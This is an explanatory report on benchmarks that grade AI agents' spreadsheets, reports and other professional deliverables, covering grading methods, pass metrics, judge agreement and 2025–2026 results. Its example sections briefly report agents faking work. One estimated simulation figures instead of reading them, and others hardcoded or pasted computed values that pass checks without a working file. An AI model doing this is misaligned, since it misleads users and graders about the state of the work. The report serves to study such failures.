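# Benchmarks that grade AI agents on complete professional work

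## What these benchmarks ask for, and the ways to grade a finished file

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a grading method that researchers use to compare AI systems. For years, most benchmarks for language models consisted of questions with short answers. In newer ones, an AI agent receives the kind of assignment a manager would give a junior colleague, such as "build a valuation model for this company", and is graded on the spreadsheets, slide decks or written reports it produces. Several of the most detailed come from finance, where the work usually ends in a spreadsheet and professional bodies have written standards for good spreadsheets.

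An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a file system, code and search. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and manages its memory. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, treats the model and the harness together as the agent. This is a sensible way to read any result in this field, since the same model can do better or worse work in a different harness. The deliverable is the finished file or set of files that a task requires. Grading it is hard because two good workbooks can look different, and a workbook with the right totals can still be useless to the person who requested it.

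### From a question to an assignment

The percentage rise in a company's revenue last year can be calculated from two figures in its annual report, and a program can compare the answer with a key. An assignment, by contrast, can require a whole workbook, as in a task from a 2015 modelling competition described in *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets. The agent receives a PDF about the purchase of Macrohard, a fictional company, with assumptions such as an interest rate of 6.5% for the next ten years. It must return a workbook that projects Macrohard's accounts and calculates the buyer's yearly return over a decade.

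That instruction leaves the agent to decide how many sheets to use, whether to forecast each product line separately, and where to put the result. The steps also depend on one another. The debt in one year depends on the cash left over from the year before, which depends on that year's profit, so an error in the second year carries through to the final figure. Yen and colleagues report that the median reference solution (an expert's finished workbook, used for comparison in grading) contains 933 function calls in their benchmark and 10 in SpreadsheetBench, an older benchmark of small spreadsheet edits.

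The work also often spans several files. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), an investment banking benchmark, an agent may have to deliver a spreadsheet and a slide deck whose numbers agree. *OdysseyBench*, by Wang, Han and colleagues, has tasks across Word, Excel, PDF, email and calendar files, and the agent must first find the relevant information in a long history of earlier exchanges.

An assignment differs from a question most, though, in what happens after delivery. Yen and colleagues describe how an analyst's financial model goes to a manager, then to vice-presidents, then to the client's own analysts. These readers know spreadsheets well and often have little time. They dispute the growth rate, type in another one and see how the return changes. Being able to read and change the file matters more to them than any single number in it.

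### The parts of a financial model

A financial model is a spreadsheet that calculates a company's or a project's finances from assumptions such as a growth rate, a tax rate or a price. These assumptions are the model's inputs, and formulas turn them into results. If cell B1 holds a growth rate and B2 holds this year's revenue, the formula =B2*(1+B1) gives next year's revenue, and the result changes whenever someone changes B1. A formula can also refer to a cell on another sheet of the workbook, so a new price on the inputs sheet can change the profit on a second sheet and the valuation on a third.

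Most models are built around three financial statements, which the SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), a brochure from the US securities regulator, explains. The income statement starts with a period's sales and subtracts costs to reach profit or loss. The balance sheet lists what the company owns (its assets) and owes (its liabilities) on one date. Assets must equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity, the part that belongs to the owners. The cash flow statement records the cash that came in and went out. It usually starts with profit from the income statement, and the cash at the end of the period appears as an asset on the balance sheet. Profit that the company keeps adds to equity.

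In a model with all three statements, a broken link usually leaves the balance sheet out of balance, so errors in the model's construction can be detected by checking the balance. ICAEW's *Financial Modelling Code* (2024), a guide from a British body of chartered accountants, recommends a visible check for this, with a small tolerance for rounding. The check does not catch unrealistic assumptions, such as an absurd growth rate, because the balance sheet still balances.

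Many models end in a valuation, usually by discounted cash flow. This method values a company by the cash it will produce, with later cash counting for less. At a discount rate of 10%, 110 next year is worth 100 today. A cash flow CF that arrives in t years is worth CF / (1 + r)^t now, where r is the discount rate, and the company is worth the sum of these amounts. Because nobody can forecast every future year, the last forecast year also includes a terminal value, which represents all the cash flows after it. Damodaran (2025), who teaches valuation at New York University, works through a company that produces 50 for its shareholders in the first year, rising to 83.49 in the fifth, plus a terminal value of 1,603. At a discount rate of 13.625%, the shares are worth 1,073, and the terminal value accounts for almost four fifths of that.

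Damodaran then deliberately discounts the same cash flows at the wrong rate. He uses 9.94%, the average cost of the company's debt and equity combined, even though the cash belongs only to shareholders. The value rises to 1,248. In a spreadsheet, one reference to the wrong cell can cause this mistake, and Excel shows no error message. A reader can find it only by following the formulas, which is a big part of why bankers and analysts care how a workbook reaches its totals.

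Financial modelling conventions make a spreadsheet quicker to read. Wall Street Prep, a training company, teaches bankers to show typed inputs in blue and formulas in black, so that a reviewer can tell at a glance which numbers are assumptions. The CFA Institute's *Financial Modeling*, a course for investment analysts, lists separating assumptions from calculations as a best practice. ICAEW recommends that modellers break complex calculations into stages and arrange the logic to run from top to bottom and left to right.

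The fault discussed most often in this literature is the hardcoded value, a number typed into a cell where a formula should calculate it. ICAEW also uses the word for a constant inside a formula, such as a tax rate typed as 20%, because anyone who wants to try 25% must find every formula that contains the old rate. The code still allows for judgment, accepting a typed 24 when it converts days into hours but not when it stands for a number of staff. Layout also calls for judgment. Yen and colleagues show two small profit calculations, one running from total revenue down to net income and the other from profit per unit upwards, and regard both as correct, though a fixed rule about row order would fail one of them.

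### Three workbooks

For example, a grader might have to check a three-year revenue projection that starts from 100 and grows 5% a year. The right answer is 100 × 1.05³, or 115.76.

Workbook A has a labelled cell with the growth rate, and each year's formula multiplies the previous year's revenue by one plus that rate. Workbook B has the same labelled cell, but no formula refers to it because the agent typed in the revenues as 105, 110.25 and 115.76. Workbook C uses formulas, but they add 5% of the original 100 every year, so revenue reaches 115 instead of the correct 115.76.

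| Workbook | Third-year revenue | Exact check | Check with 1% tolerance | Third-year revenue after growth changes to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: linked formulas | 115.76 | pass | pass | 133.10 |
| B: typed numbers | 115.76 | pass | pass | 115.76 |
| C: adds 5 each year | 115.00 | fail | pass | 130.00 |

An exact check to two decimals passes A and B but fails C. Graders often allow a tolerance because correct workbooks can differ through rounding, but a tolerance of 1% also passes C, whose answer is off by only 0.66%. If someone then changes the growth cell from 5% to 10%, A correctly changes to 133.10 and B stays the same. C changes to 130, an error of 2.3%, so it now fails the check even with the 1% tolerance.

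Financial modellers have long tested their own work by changing inputs. ICAEW advises them to predict how the results should respond to a change, make it and compare. The rubric of *MBABench-2.0* (2026) includes a harsher test, in which the financial model must keep working when revenue is halved, an asset's useful life is tripled or the valuation date is moved twelve months later.

Both faults occur in agents' real work. Yen and colleagues report that an agent asked to sum four quarters of earnings used the wrong four, but the quarterly figures were so similar that it still got the expected answer. In another task, a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, the agent calculated the results outside Excel and pasted them in, so no reviewer could have traced the numbers, though all of them were correct.

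### Ways to grade a finished file

The cheapest grader is a program that opens the file and compares values, as in SpreadsheetBench. It gives the same verdict every time, and it can catch B if its author included the changed input. But the program needs a way to locate each value. If the agent chose the workbook's layout, the growth rate may be on any sheet, under any label, and a program that reads a fixed cell will fail good work that puts the answer elsewhere. Xu and colleagues make the broader point that such checks establish only whether a file meets the requirements their tests cover.

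People can compare two deliverables and say which is better. In GDPval, for example, experts in an occupation compare an agent's deliverable with a professional's without knowing which is which. These graders can judge the whole file, including qualities that nobody thought to write down, and would presumably prefer A to B after looking at the formulas. However, a comparison only shows which file is better. Many people would judge B better than C, but that does not make B fit for use. An agent's win rate also depends on the quality of the professional's file.

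Grading by client acceptance directly tests whether the person who ordered the work would take it. In the Remote Labor Index, as Xu and colleagues describe it, evaluators judge as a reasonable client would whether the agent's deliverable completes the project at least as well as the human one. This catches files that are nearly right but still unusable. But a yes or no gives little information about what went wrong, and the answer depends on the client's needs. A client who wants one figure for a slide might accept B, while one who plans to vary the growth rate would send it back.

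A rubric breaks the judgment into pieces. It is a list of criteria, each usually marked met or unmet, and often with weights for importance. For the revenue task it might contain these:

- third-year revenue is 115.76 (weight 5)
- each year's revenue comes from a formula that uses the growth cell (weight 3)
- the growth rate has its own labelled cell (weight 2)

With a rubric, a grader can record that B has the right answer but the wrong construction, and that the reverse is true of C. A rubric doesn't cover anything its writers left out. For example, none of these three lines penalises an unreadable formula.

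Professionals can apply a rubric, but their time is expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. In the simplest setup, the judge receives the task, the criteria and the deliverable as text and returns its verdicts. Text may not be enough for office files. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, point out that formula structure, layout data and references between files are lost when software converts a file to text or an image. If the text contains only displayed values, A and B become identical.

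An agentic judge can also open files and run code, so it can read B's cells, find no formulas and mark the second criterion unmet. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of these systems, contrasts them with passive judges that work only from what they receive. But Xu and colleagues note that the extra steps can lead to missed checks or unstable judgments. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested language models as judges of research reports and code, and found substantial noise in their verdicts on fine-grained criteria, even from advanced models. Taking the majority of several verdicts helped, but each added verdict helped less.

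Some benchmarks grade an agent's steps as well as the result, using the trajectory, which is the record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. B's trajectory would show the agent working out the figures in a script and typing them in, and C's would show the step at which the wrong formula appeared. Credit for steps also separates an agent that failed near the end from one that never started. ToolSandbox, a benchmark in the survey by Xu and colleagues, lists events that must and must not occur, and gives a score of zero if any forbidden event happens. Grading steps risks marking down a sound method that the benchmark's designers did not foresee, or rewarding tidy steps that end in a bad file.

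### From verdicts to numbers

A deliverable's score is the weighted share of criteria that it meets. On the small rubric above, A scores 100%, B 70% and C 50%. The pass rate is the share of tasks whose deliverable meets the benchmark's standard for acceptable work, so if 4 deliverables out of 10 meet it, the pass rate is 40%. The two measures can differ widely. An agent that scores 90% on every task averages 90%, but its pass rate is zero if passing requires meeting every criterion. Neither number means much without a human baseline, which is the result that professionals get on the same tasks under the same grading. An agent's score of 60% looks poor if professionals reach 95%, but respectable if they reach 65%.

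An agent's results also vary from run to run. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs passes, and pass^k is the share on which all k runs pass. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because a business that serves customers needs an agent that succeeds every time. Suppose an agent passes three of four runs on a task. All six possible pairs of runs include at least one pass, and three pairs include two, so the estimates are 100% for pass@2 and 50% for pass^2. If a grader gives scores, both measures need a passing threshold, which *Claw-Eval* (2026) sets at 0.75.

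An agent's average success rate is not enough to calculate pass@3 and pass^3. If every run passes with probability 0.7, independently of the others, pass@3 is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and pass^3 is 0.7³, or 34.3%. But *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when runs share a cause of success or failure, pass^k is at least as high as this formula gives, and often higher. In the extreme case, an agent always passes seven tasks out of ten and never passes the other three, so its average, pass@3 and pass^3 are all 70%. Only repeated runs can distinguish these two agents, and according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only pass@1, too often from one run.

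A judge can raise a false alarm by marking a met criterion as unmet, or miss a violation by marking an unmet criterion as met. If experts find that 66 of 100 equally weighted criteria are met, a judge with 6 false alarms and 10 missed violations reports a score of 70% instead of 66%. The 16 wrong verdicts change the score by only four points because the two kinds of error partly cancel. A judge can therefore produce plausible scores while being unreliable on individual criteria.

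This judge agrees with the experts on 84 criteria out of 100, but two graders who marked at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge marks 70% of criteria as met and the experts 66%, so they would agree by chance on 0.70 × 0.66 + 0.30 × 0.34, or 56.4%, of criteria. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564), about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance (*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*).

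Correcting for chance agreement matters on real files. Dücker and colleagues had two investment bankers grade the same deliverables independently. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.82. A senior reviewer settled the final verdicts, in which 66.3% of the criteria were met. A judge that marked every criterion "met" without opening a file would therefore be right on 66.3% of them, but its kappa would be zero.

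## Checks run by a program: SpreadsheetBench and Agents' Last Exam

Before a program can grade a file, a benchmark's designers must decide what the right answer is and where the agent has to put it. These decisions are fairly easy for a short spreadsheet edit and much harder for a week of professional work.

### Comparing cells in a recalculated workbook

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 912 questions from four Excel forums and blogs, chosen because somebody had already solved them and a program could test the answers. GPT-4 condensed each discussion into a single instruction, which annotators then checked. Forum users can put an answer wherever they like, so the annotators added a required location to the instruction, such as cells D2 to D6. A model fails if it puts the right values anywhere else.

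The model usually answers with a short Python program that edits the workbook. The benchmark runs this program and compares the resulting cells with the reference solution. Formulas complicate the comparison because an Excel file stores each formula separately from its last calculated result, and common Python libraries write the formula without calculating its result. A grader that compares values therefore needs a spreadsheet program such as LibreOffice to recalculate the file first. Otherwise, the grader may read a correct formula as an empty cell.

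A program can also produce the right answer for one workbook by luck, or because the model typed the answer into the code. To catch this, the annotators changed the data in most workbooks twice and worked out the new answers, which gave three test workbooks per instruction. They concentrated on awkward cases, such as cells that should contain zeros but are empty. The model writes its program once, and the benchmark runs it on all three workbooks. In the revenue example from the previous section, a program that writes 115.76 into the third-year cell passes when growth is 5% but fails on a second workbook where growth is 10% and the answer is 133.10.

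But a program passes on all three workbooks if it reads the growth rate, calculates the revenue in Python and writes the result as a number. Its output is still workbook B, in which the revenue stays the same when the user changes the growth rate. The three variants test the model's code, not the file the user receives. To test the file, a grader would have to change an input in the finished workbook and recalculate it.

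Ma and colleagues report two scores:

- soft score = the average share of test workbooks passed per instruction
- hard score = the share of instructions with every test workbook passed

GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, had a soft score of 18.4% and a hard score of 15.0% with one attempt at each program. Each instruction had three workbooks, so the gap between the scores means that GPT-4o's code worked on some but not all workbooks for roughly 5% to 10% of instructions. Some of that code would have passed a test on a single workbook.

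Four Excel experts who tried 50 of the instructions scored 71.3% with partial credit and 62.0% without it. These figures imply that between 7 and 14 of their 50 solutions worked on only some of the workbooks, so people write fragile formulas too. Some of the experts' other failures may come from ambiguous forum questions. If so, a perfect score was never realistic.

These launch results are now out of date. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), also from Renmin University of China, describes current models as strong on the existing benchmarks and uses much larger workbooks.

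### Longer tasks made from finished workbooks

For *SpreadsheetBench 2*, finance professionals built complete workbooks from company filings and other business data, then removed parts or inserted errors. The agent receives the altered workbook with an instruction, and the original serves as the reference solution. Of the 321 tasks, 100 ask the agent to complete a financial model, 97 to fill in a simpler template, 100 to find and repair errors, and 24 to make charts. On average, a workbook has about 12 sheets and a task requires changes to 594 cells.

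This construction lets a program grade long tasks because most of the layout already exists. An agent that has to fill row 25 of a ratio sheet has no reason to put the answer anywhere else. Financial models built from scratch, as in MBABench, have no such fixed positions. The designers also required every task to have exactly one solution. Two experts who had not written the task tried each task without seeing the reference, and the team dropped about 80 of its 400 candidates.

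The grading program first finds the target cells, which are the cells that must change to turn the input into the reference. It then calculates the share of target cells with matching values. For a task to count as fully correct, every cell in the workbook must match, including those the agent should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, had these results:

| Task type | Target cells matched | Tasks fully correct |
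|---|---|---|
| Template | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Financial model | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Debugging | 50.4% | 12.0% |

Opus 4.6 had an overall accuracy of 34.9%, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 26.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 23.7%. The overall figure combines the share of workbooks that were fully right with, for charts, the average share of rubric criteria met. Without the charts, Opus 4.6 got 97 of 297 workbooks fully right, or 32.7%. These models date from around the beginning of 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

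One debugging task shows how an agent can match most cells and still deliver a bad workbook. Opus 4.6 had to find amounts counted twice in a 13-sheet model of Monro, a US car-repair chain. It found three errors but repaired only two, because it grouped the third with patterns it considered ambiguous. Almost 90% of the target cells matched. But the same leases still appeared under both short-term and long-term liabilities, and one cell that depended on them came to 1,259 instead of 1,094, so failing the whole workbook seems right.

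The verdict is more debatable in a model of Procter & Gamble, where the agent had to calculate the ratio of debt to equity. The agent counted both short-term and long-term borrowing as debt and got 0.46. The reference answer is 0.23 because it counts only long-term borrowing, which *SpreadsheetBench 2* treats as the convention. The program marks the cell wrong, although analysts use both definitions. The agent should probably have checked how the rest of the workbook defines debt, but a manager could have settled the matter with one question. *SpreadsheetBench 2* acknowledges that exact matching may reject some equivalent solutions.

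Comparing values can also miss a hardcoded number. If a formula contains a typed 5% and the input cell also holds 5%, the result is the same whether or not the agent replaces the typed number with a link to the cell. The typed numbers inserted for this benchmark seem to change the results in many cases, since Opus 4.6 matched only 39.5% of the target cells in tasks of this type.

Most of Opus 4.6's failures came from reading too little of the workbook before editing it, or from changing the wrong cells. In a banking model, it wrote formulas from general financial knowledge without checking which rows held the figures it needed, and only 3 of 73 target cells matched. It also filled cells that other formulas needed to be empty, which broke working parts of the workbook.

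Charts are the exception to grading by value. They vary too much in type and layout for a simple comparison, so a vision-language model judges them against a rubric with criteria such as "The X-axis starts at $15.00". On the same charts, Opus 4.6 scored 62.5% with GLM-4.6V as the judge and 71.1% with GPT-5.5, although both judges ranked the eight models in a similar order. People with finance experience checked 806 verdicts on Opus 4.6's charts and agreed with GLM-4.6V on 90.9% of them, and with the majority of three judges on 94.5%.

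### Making professional work checkable

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends program checks beyond spreadsheets. The benchmark, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including engineering, medicine, finance and film. Practitioners submit projects from their own work that originally took days or weeks. Engineers set up a virtual machine with the necessary software and input files, and write a script that scores the deliverable from 0 to 1. If the only proposed way to grade a task is to ask a model whether the result looks right, reviewers send the task back for redesign or drop it.

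One task comes from the design of moulds for plastic parts. Engineers simulate how molten plastic will fill a mould and use the results to decide on the tooling and the process. The agent receives a project in Moldex3D, a simulation program, with a four-cavity mould and a file of process settings. It must apply the settings, run the simulation and fill in a template with the results, including the injection pressure, clamping force, cooling time and part weight.

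The grading script first rejects a results file that is missing, unreadable or entirely blank. It then compares each number with a hidden reference from the simulation software, allowing an error of 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.476 on this task. It set up the simulation properly but estimated some of the numbers instead of reading them from the finished results. Such estimates can look plausible to a hurried reader but seldom fall within 1% of the true value.

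This works because the simulation produces definite numbers and the template specifies where they go. The script does not test an engineer's next step, deciding whether the mould or the process needs to change.

Most tasks in the benchmark use the same combination of a gate and a score. In a machining task, the agent writes the instructions for a milling machine. The script simulates the cutting, samples 10,000 points on the surface of the part and calculates:

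score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm of the reference) + 0.30 × (share within 2 mm)

If 80% of the points are within 0.3 mm and all of them are within 2 mm, the score is 0.86. But if the cutting tool would collide with something, the score is zero, however good the shape is. That rule is sensible because a collision can wreck the machine. In other tasks, such a gate can hide partial success. An agent that had to transcribe an orchestral recording exported a MIDI file but apparently not the printed score, so the script gave it zero without comparing the notes.

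According to Sun and colleagues, 93.2% of the published task designs use only code for grading. The rest need a model as the judge, mostly for images such as rendered scenes. The judge answers narrow questions, and code turns the answers into a score. When the task is to recreate a video game, for example, the judge first checks for an orange circle in the corner of the window, which indicates that the agent used the right software. It then answers questions such as whether the map has the same layout as the original. This limits the judge's role, but a wrong answer to a gate question like the first one can still make the agent fail the whole task.

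### Results by tier and date

The public tasks fall into three tiers, with some overlap. Near-Term has 67 tasks that agents could already partly complete, Full-Spectrum has at least one task from each of the 55 fields, and Last-Exam has the 38 hardest. An agent passes a task only with full credit. Sun and colleagues report these pass rates for the three best combinations of harness and model, using models available in June 2026:

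| Harness and model | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | All public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

The benchmark's launch results can therefore be correctly quoted as 0%, 2.6% or almost one in four. Most agents had a pass rate of 0% in the Last-Exam tier, where passing one of the 38 tasks gives 2.6%. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed almost one in four of all the public tasks. Average scores are much higher than pass rates. The same agent averaged 64.7% on Near-Term tasks and 11.2% on Last-Exam tasks.

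Agents have improved considerably since June. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on the original public tasks, with a pass rate of 38.2%, according to *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark. A newer version of the benchmark has 122 public tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon led its leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, in late November 2026, with a pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4%.

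The rise from 24.0% to 38.2% on the original tasks is a large gain for about half a year, and it is a fairer comparison than 24% to 46%, because the tasks changed between those two results. Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% of the newer set and 38.2% of the original, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6% and 34.2%, so the newer set appears to be somewhat easier.

Neither leaderboard separates the tiers. An agent could pass 38% of the original tasks without passing any of the 38 hardest, so the overall figures do not show whether the Last-Exam tier has become any easier. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a figure of 75.8% from a Google DeepMind model card of November 2026, but that is an average score on the newer set and is not comparable with pass rates.

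The harness also affects these results, though less than the model does. Sun and colleagues ran 12 models in one harness and found that their pass rates differed by up to 16.8 percentage points. Switching harnesses changed GPT-5.5's pass rate by up to 4.9 points and Opus 4.7's by up to 7.2. The top entries on the newer leaderboard are only a few points apart and run in different harnesses, so their order is weak evidence of which model is better.

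### What program checks gain and lose

Grading by program is cheap compared with running the agent. One run of a leading agent on one task in Agents' Last Exam costs $3 to $10 on average and can take hours, while most of the grading scripts don't need a paid model. Anyone who has the saved files can rerun the scripts and get the same score. If a model were the judge, an update to that model could change the ranking of agents on a leaderboard even if the agents had not changed. Sun and colleagues also argue that general questions about quality are too vague to distinguish correct work from nearly correct work.

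A script will still fail good work every time if the reference solution is wrong or the tolerance is too tight. Repeating the grading will not expose the error, so people have to find it by checking the task beforehand. The reviewers of Agents' Last Exam look for wrong references and for tolerances that are too strict or too loose. *SpreadsheetBench 2* has independent experts solve the tasks as a trial, which is probably a stronger safeguard, because an expert who reaches a different answer shows that the task can be read another way.

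Layout is harder to handle. All three benchmarks specify where the answer goes, using a cell range, an existing workbook or a template. When Sun and colleagues had language models sort the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 by cause, about 10% were outputs in the wrong format, place or structure. Some of those files would also have annoyed a client, but a person can often find a correct answer in an unexpected place.

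Many qualities that matter to the recipient have no test. It is hard to write a test for whether a colleague could follow the workbook, whether the assumptions are reasonable, or whether a report highlights the right risk.

The need for a test also limits which work a benchmark can include. Ma and colleagues discarded forum questions that they could not test, *SpreadsheetBench 2* required a single solution, and Sun and colleagues include only work whose results they can check objectively. Agents may well do better on such tasks than on the rest of a professional's job, because developers can train them with the same kind of automatic check. A pass rate of 46% on checkable tasks therefore doesn't mean that agents can do 46% of professional work.

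## GDPval: experts compare an agent's work with a professional's

Much professional work has no single correct result that a program could check against. Two good nursing care plans, for example, can differ in almost every sentence. GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in September 2025, can include such work because experts grade an agent's deliverable by comparing it with a professional's.

### Tasks from 44 occupations

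*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, these are the occupations with the highest total wages among those that consist mostly of computer work. GPT-4o classified each occupation's tasks as digital or non-digital, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its work was digital. The occupations include lawyers, registered nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and concierges, and workers in all 44 together earn about $3 trillion a year.

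The task writers had 14 years of professional experience on average. They built each task around real work products from their jobs and supplied both the request and a finished deliverable. Other people reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI has released 220 of them, five per occupation. The median released task takes a professional about five hours, and the longest takes 100.

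Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one of the released tasks, a job for an audio technician with a touring band. The agent must draw a one-page plan of the stage that shows where each musician stands, with icons for the amplifiers, microphones and monitor speakers. The front of the stage must be at the bottom of the page, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top. A program could check that the file is a single landscape page, but it could hardly check whether a crew in an unfamiliar venue could set up the stage from the plan.

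### How comparisons become a score

An expert in the task's occupation grades the work. The expert receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables and explains the ranking in writing. One comparison takes more than an hour on average. For the launch results, each model did every released task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

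The graders could sometimes guess which file came from an AI. OpenAI removed model names from the file names but didn't change the style of the work. Its own models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Such clues could have influenced a grader with strong feelings about AI.

Each comparison ends in a win, a tie or a loss for the agent, and OpenAI's headline figure is the share of wins and ties together. The public leaderboard also has a rate for wins alone, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses by default in its own chart. The choice can change the conclusion, as it does for these two invented agents with 100 comparisons each:

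| Agent | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins or ties | Ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 55 | 5 | 40 | 60% | 57.5% |
| Y | 25 | 35 | 40 | 60% | 42.5% |

X and Y both have a headline figure of 60%, but only X beats the professionals more often than it loses to them. An agent exactly as good as the professionals wins as often as it loses, so any ties put its headline figure above 50%. If a fifth of its comparisons are ties, it wins 40% of them and has a headline figure of 60%.

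Counting ties makes sense for a manager who would be happy with either file, because the agent's file costs much less. But a score that includes ties does not show that agents do better work than professionals.

### What experts preferred in 2025

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result at launch, with wins or ties in 47.6% of comparisons. It lost the other 52.4%, so the professionals won more often than it did. A cost analysis by Patwardhan and colleagues gives win rates of 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o, released about a year earlier. OpenAI created the benchmark, so a competitor's model coming first is some reassurance that the grading did not favor OpenAI's models.

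Claude led for every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 did best. This fits the experts' comments, in which Claude's strength was layout and GPT-5's was accuracy. The differences by file type can't be attributed to the models alone, though, because the two models ran in different harnesses. OpenAI used Claude through Anthropic's own interface, to include a new feature for creating files, and gave its own models web search and a code interpreter. The tasks that require slides or spreadsheets also come from different occupations than those that require only text.

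Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the experts' written explanations by the main reason for each choice. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they did not follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently left out promised files or did not use the reference data. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors.

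OpenAI easily fixed some of these problems with a general prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and to convert each file into images and look at them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. Part of the gap between GPT-5 and the professionals probably came from presentation, which experts notice at once but which is a poor guide to the quality of the analysis.

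Agents did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

### How far the graders agree

Two experts often disagree about which file is better. To measure this, Patwardhan and colleagues give each verdict a value of 1 if the grader prefers the agent's file, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with verdicts H₁ and H₂:

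agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

Two verdicts score 1 if they match, 0 if they are opposite, and one half if only one of them is a tie. By this measure, agreement between the experts averaged 70.8%.

That is a modest result, because two graders who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time. Chance agreement is even higher when one side usually wins. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, and two graders who picked the professional's file 87.5% of the time, at random and without looking at the work, would agree in 78% of cases. Patwardhan and colleagues consider Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, less suitable here because the verdicts have three ordered levels. But weighted kappa handles such data and would have been informative.

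The two bankers in the study by Dücker and colleagues agreed much more often, on 92.1% of criteria. Experts can probably agree more easily on whether a workbook meets a specific criterion than on whether one whole report is better than another. Some of the disagreement in GDPval may also be legitimate, since one manager wants a short memo and another a thorough one. These differences in taste largely cancel out over 1,980 comparisons, so a model's overall rate can be fairly stable even though a single verdict is not. But a preference that most experts share, such as one for a polished layout, does not cancel out.

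OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which uses GPT-5, to predict the experts' choices. It agreed with them 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. It agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that language models favour their own output. The grader has no internet access and can run only Python, so OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 released tasks from automated grading. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) presents it as an experimental service that is not yet reliable enough to replace experts.

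### Results since the launch

Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from the first half of 2026, gives these results against the professionals:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1% of its comparisons. Unless almost 70% of them were ties, it beat the professionals more often than it lost to them, which no model had done when GDPval launched. The order of the top five models is much less reliable. If the figures come from the 220 released tasks, the sampling error could be as large as five points either way. The comparison includes other companies' models, which heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* points out are missing from several other results in the same announcement.

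OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a stronger model released later in 2026, has no GDPval result. For professional work, OpenAI instead reports 41.4% on AutomationBench (workflows across business software), 95.9% on BenchCAD (computer-aided design), and 50.0% on a set of internal design tasks. It also reports 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which looks like an average score because it is well above the model's pass rates on that benchmark.

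OpenAI does not explain why it left GDPval out. The most likely reason is that a model with wins or ties in 85% of comparisons has little room to improve.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra's slides, spreadsheets and documents follow users' templates and the conventions of their field more closely. On Agents' Last Exam, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. This is a real gain on long professional tasks, but it is weak evidence about templates and conventions because programs grade most of the benchmark by comparing results with a reference. A blind comparison by experts would test that claim more directly.

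### GDPval-AA: language models as the graders

Patwardhan and colleagues argued that GDPval has no upper limit, because a stronger model can replace the professional in the comparison. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a similar benchmark called GDPval-AA, which compares agents with each other instead of with professionals and uses language models instead of experts as graders.

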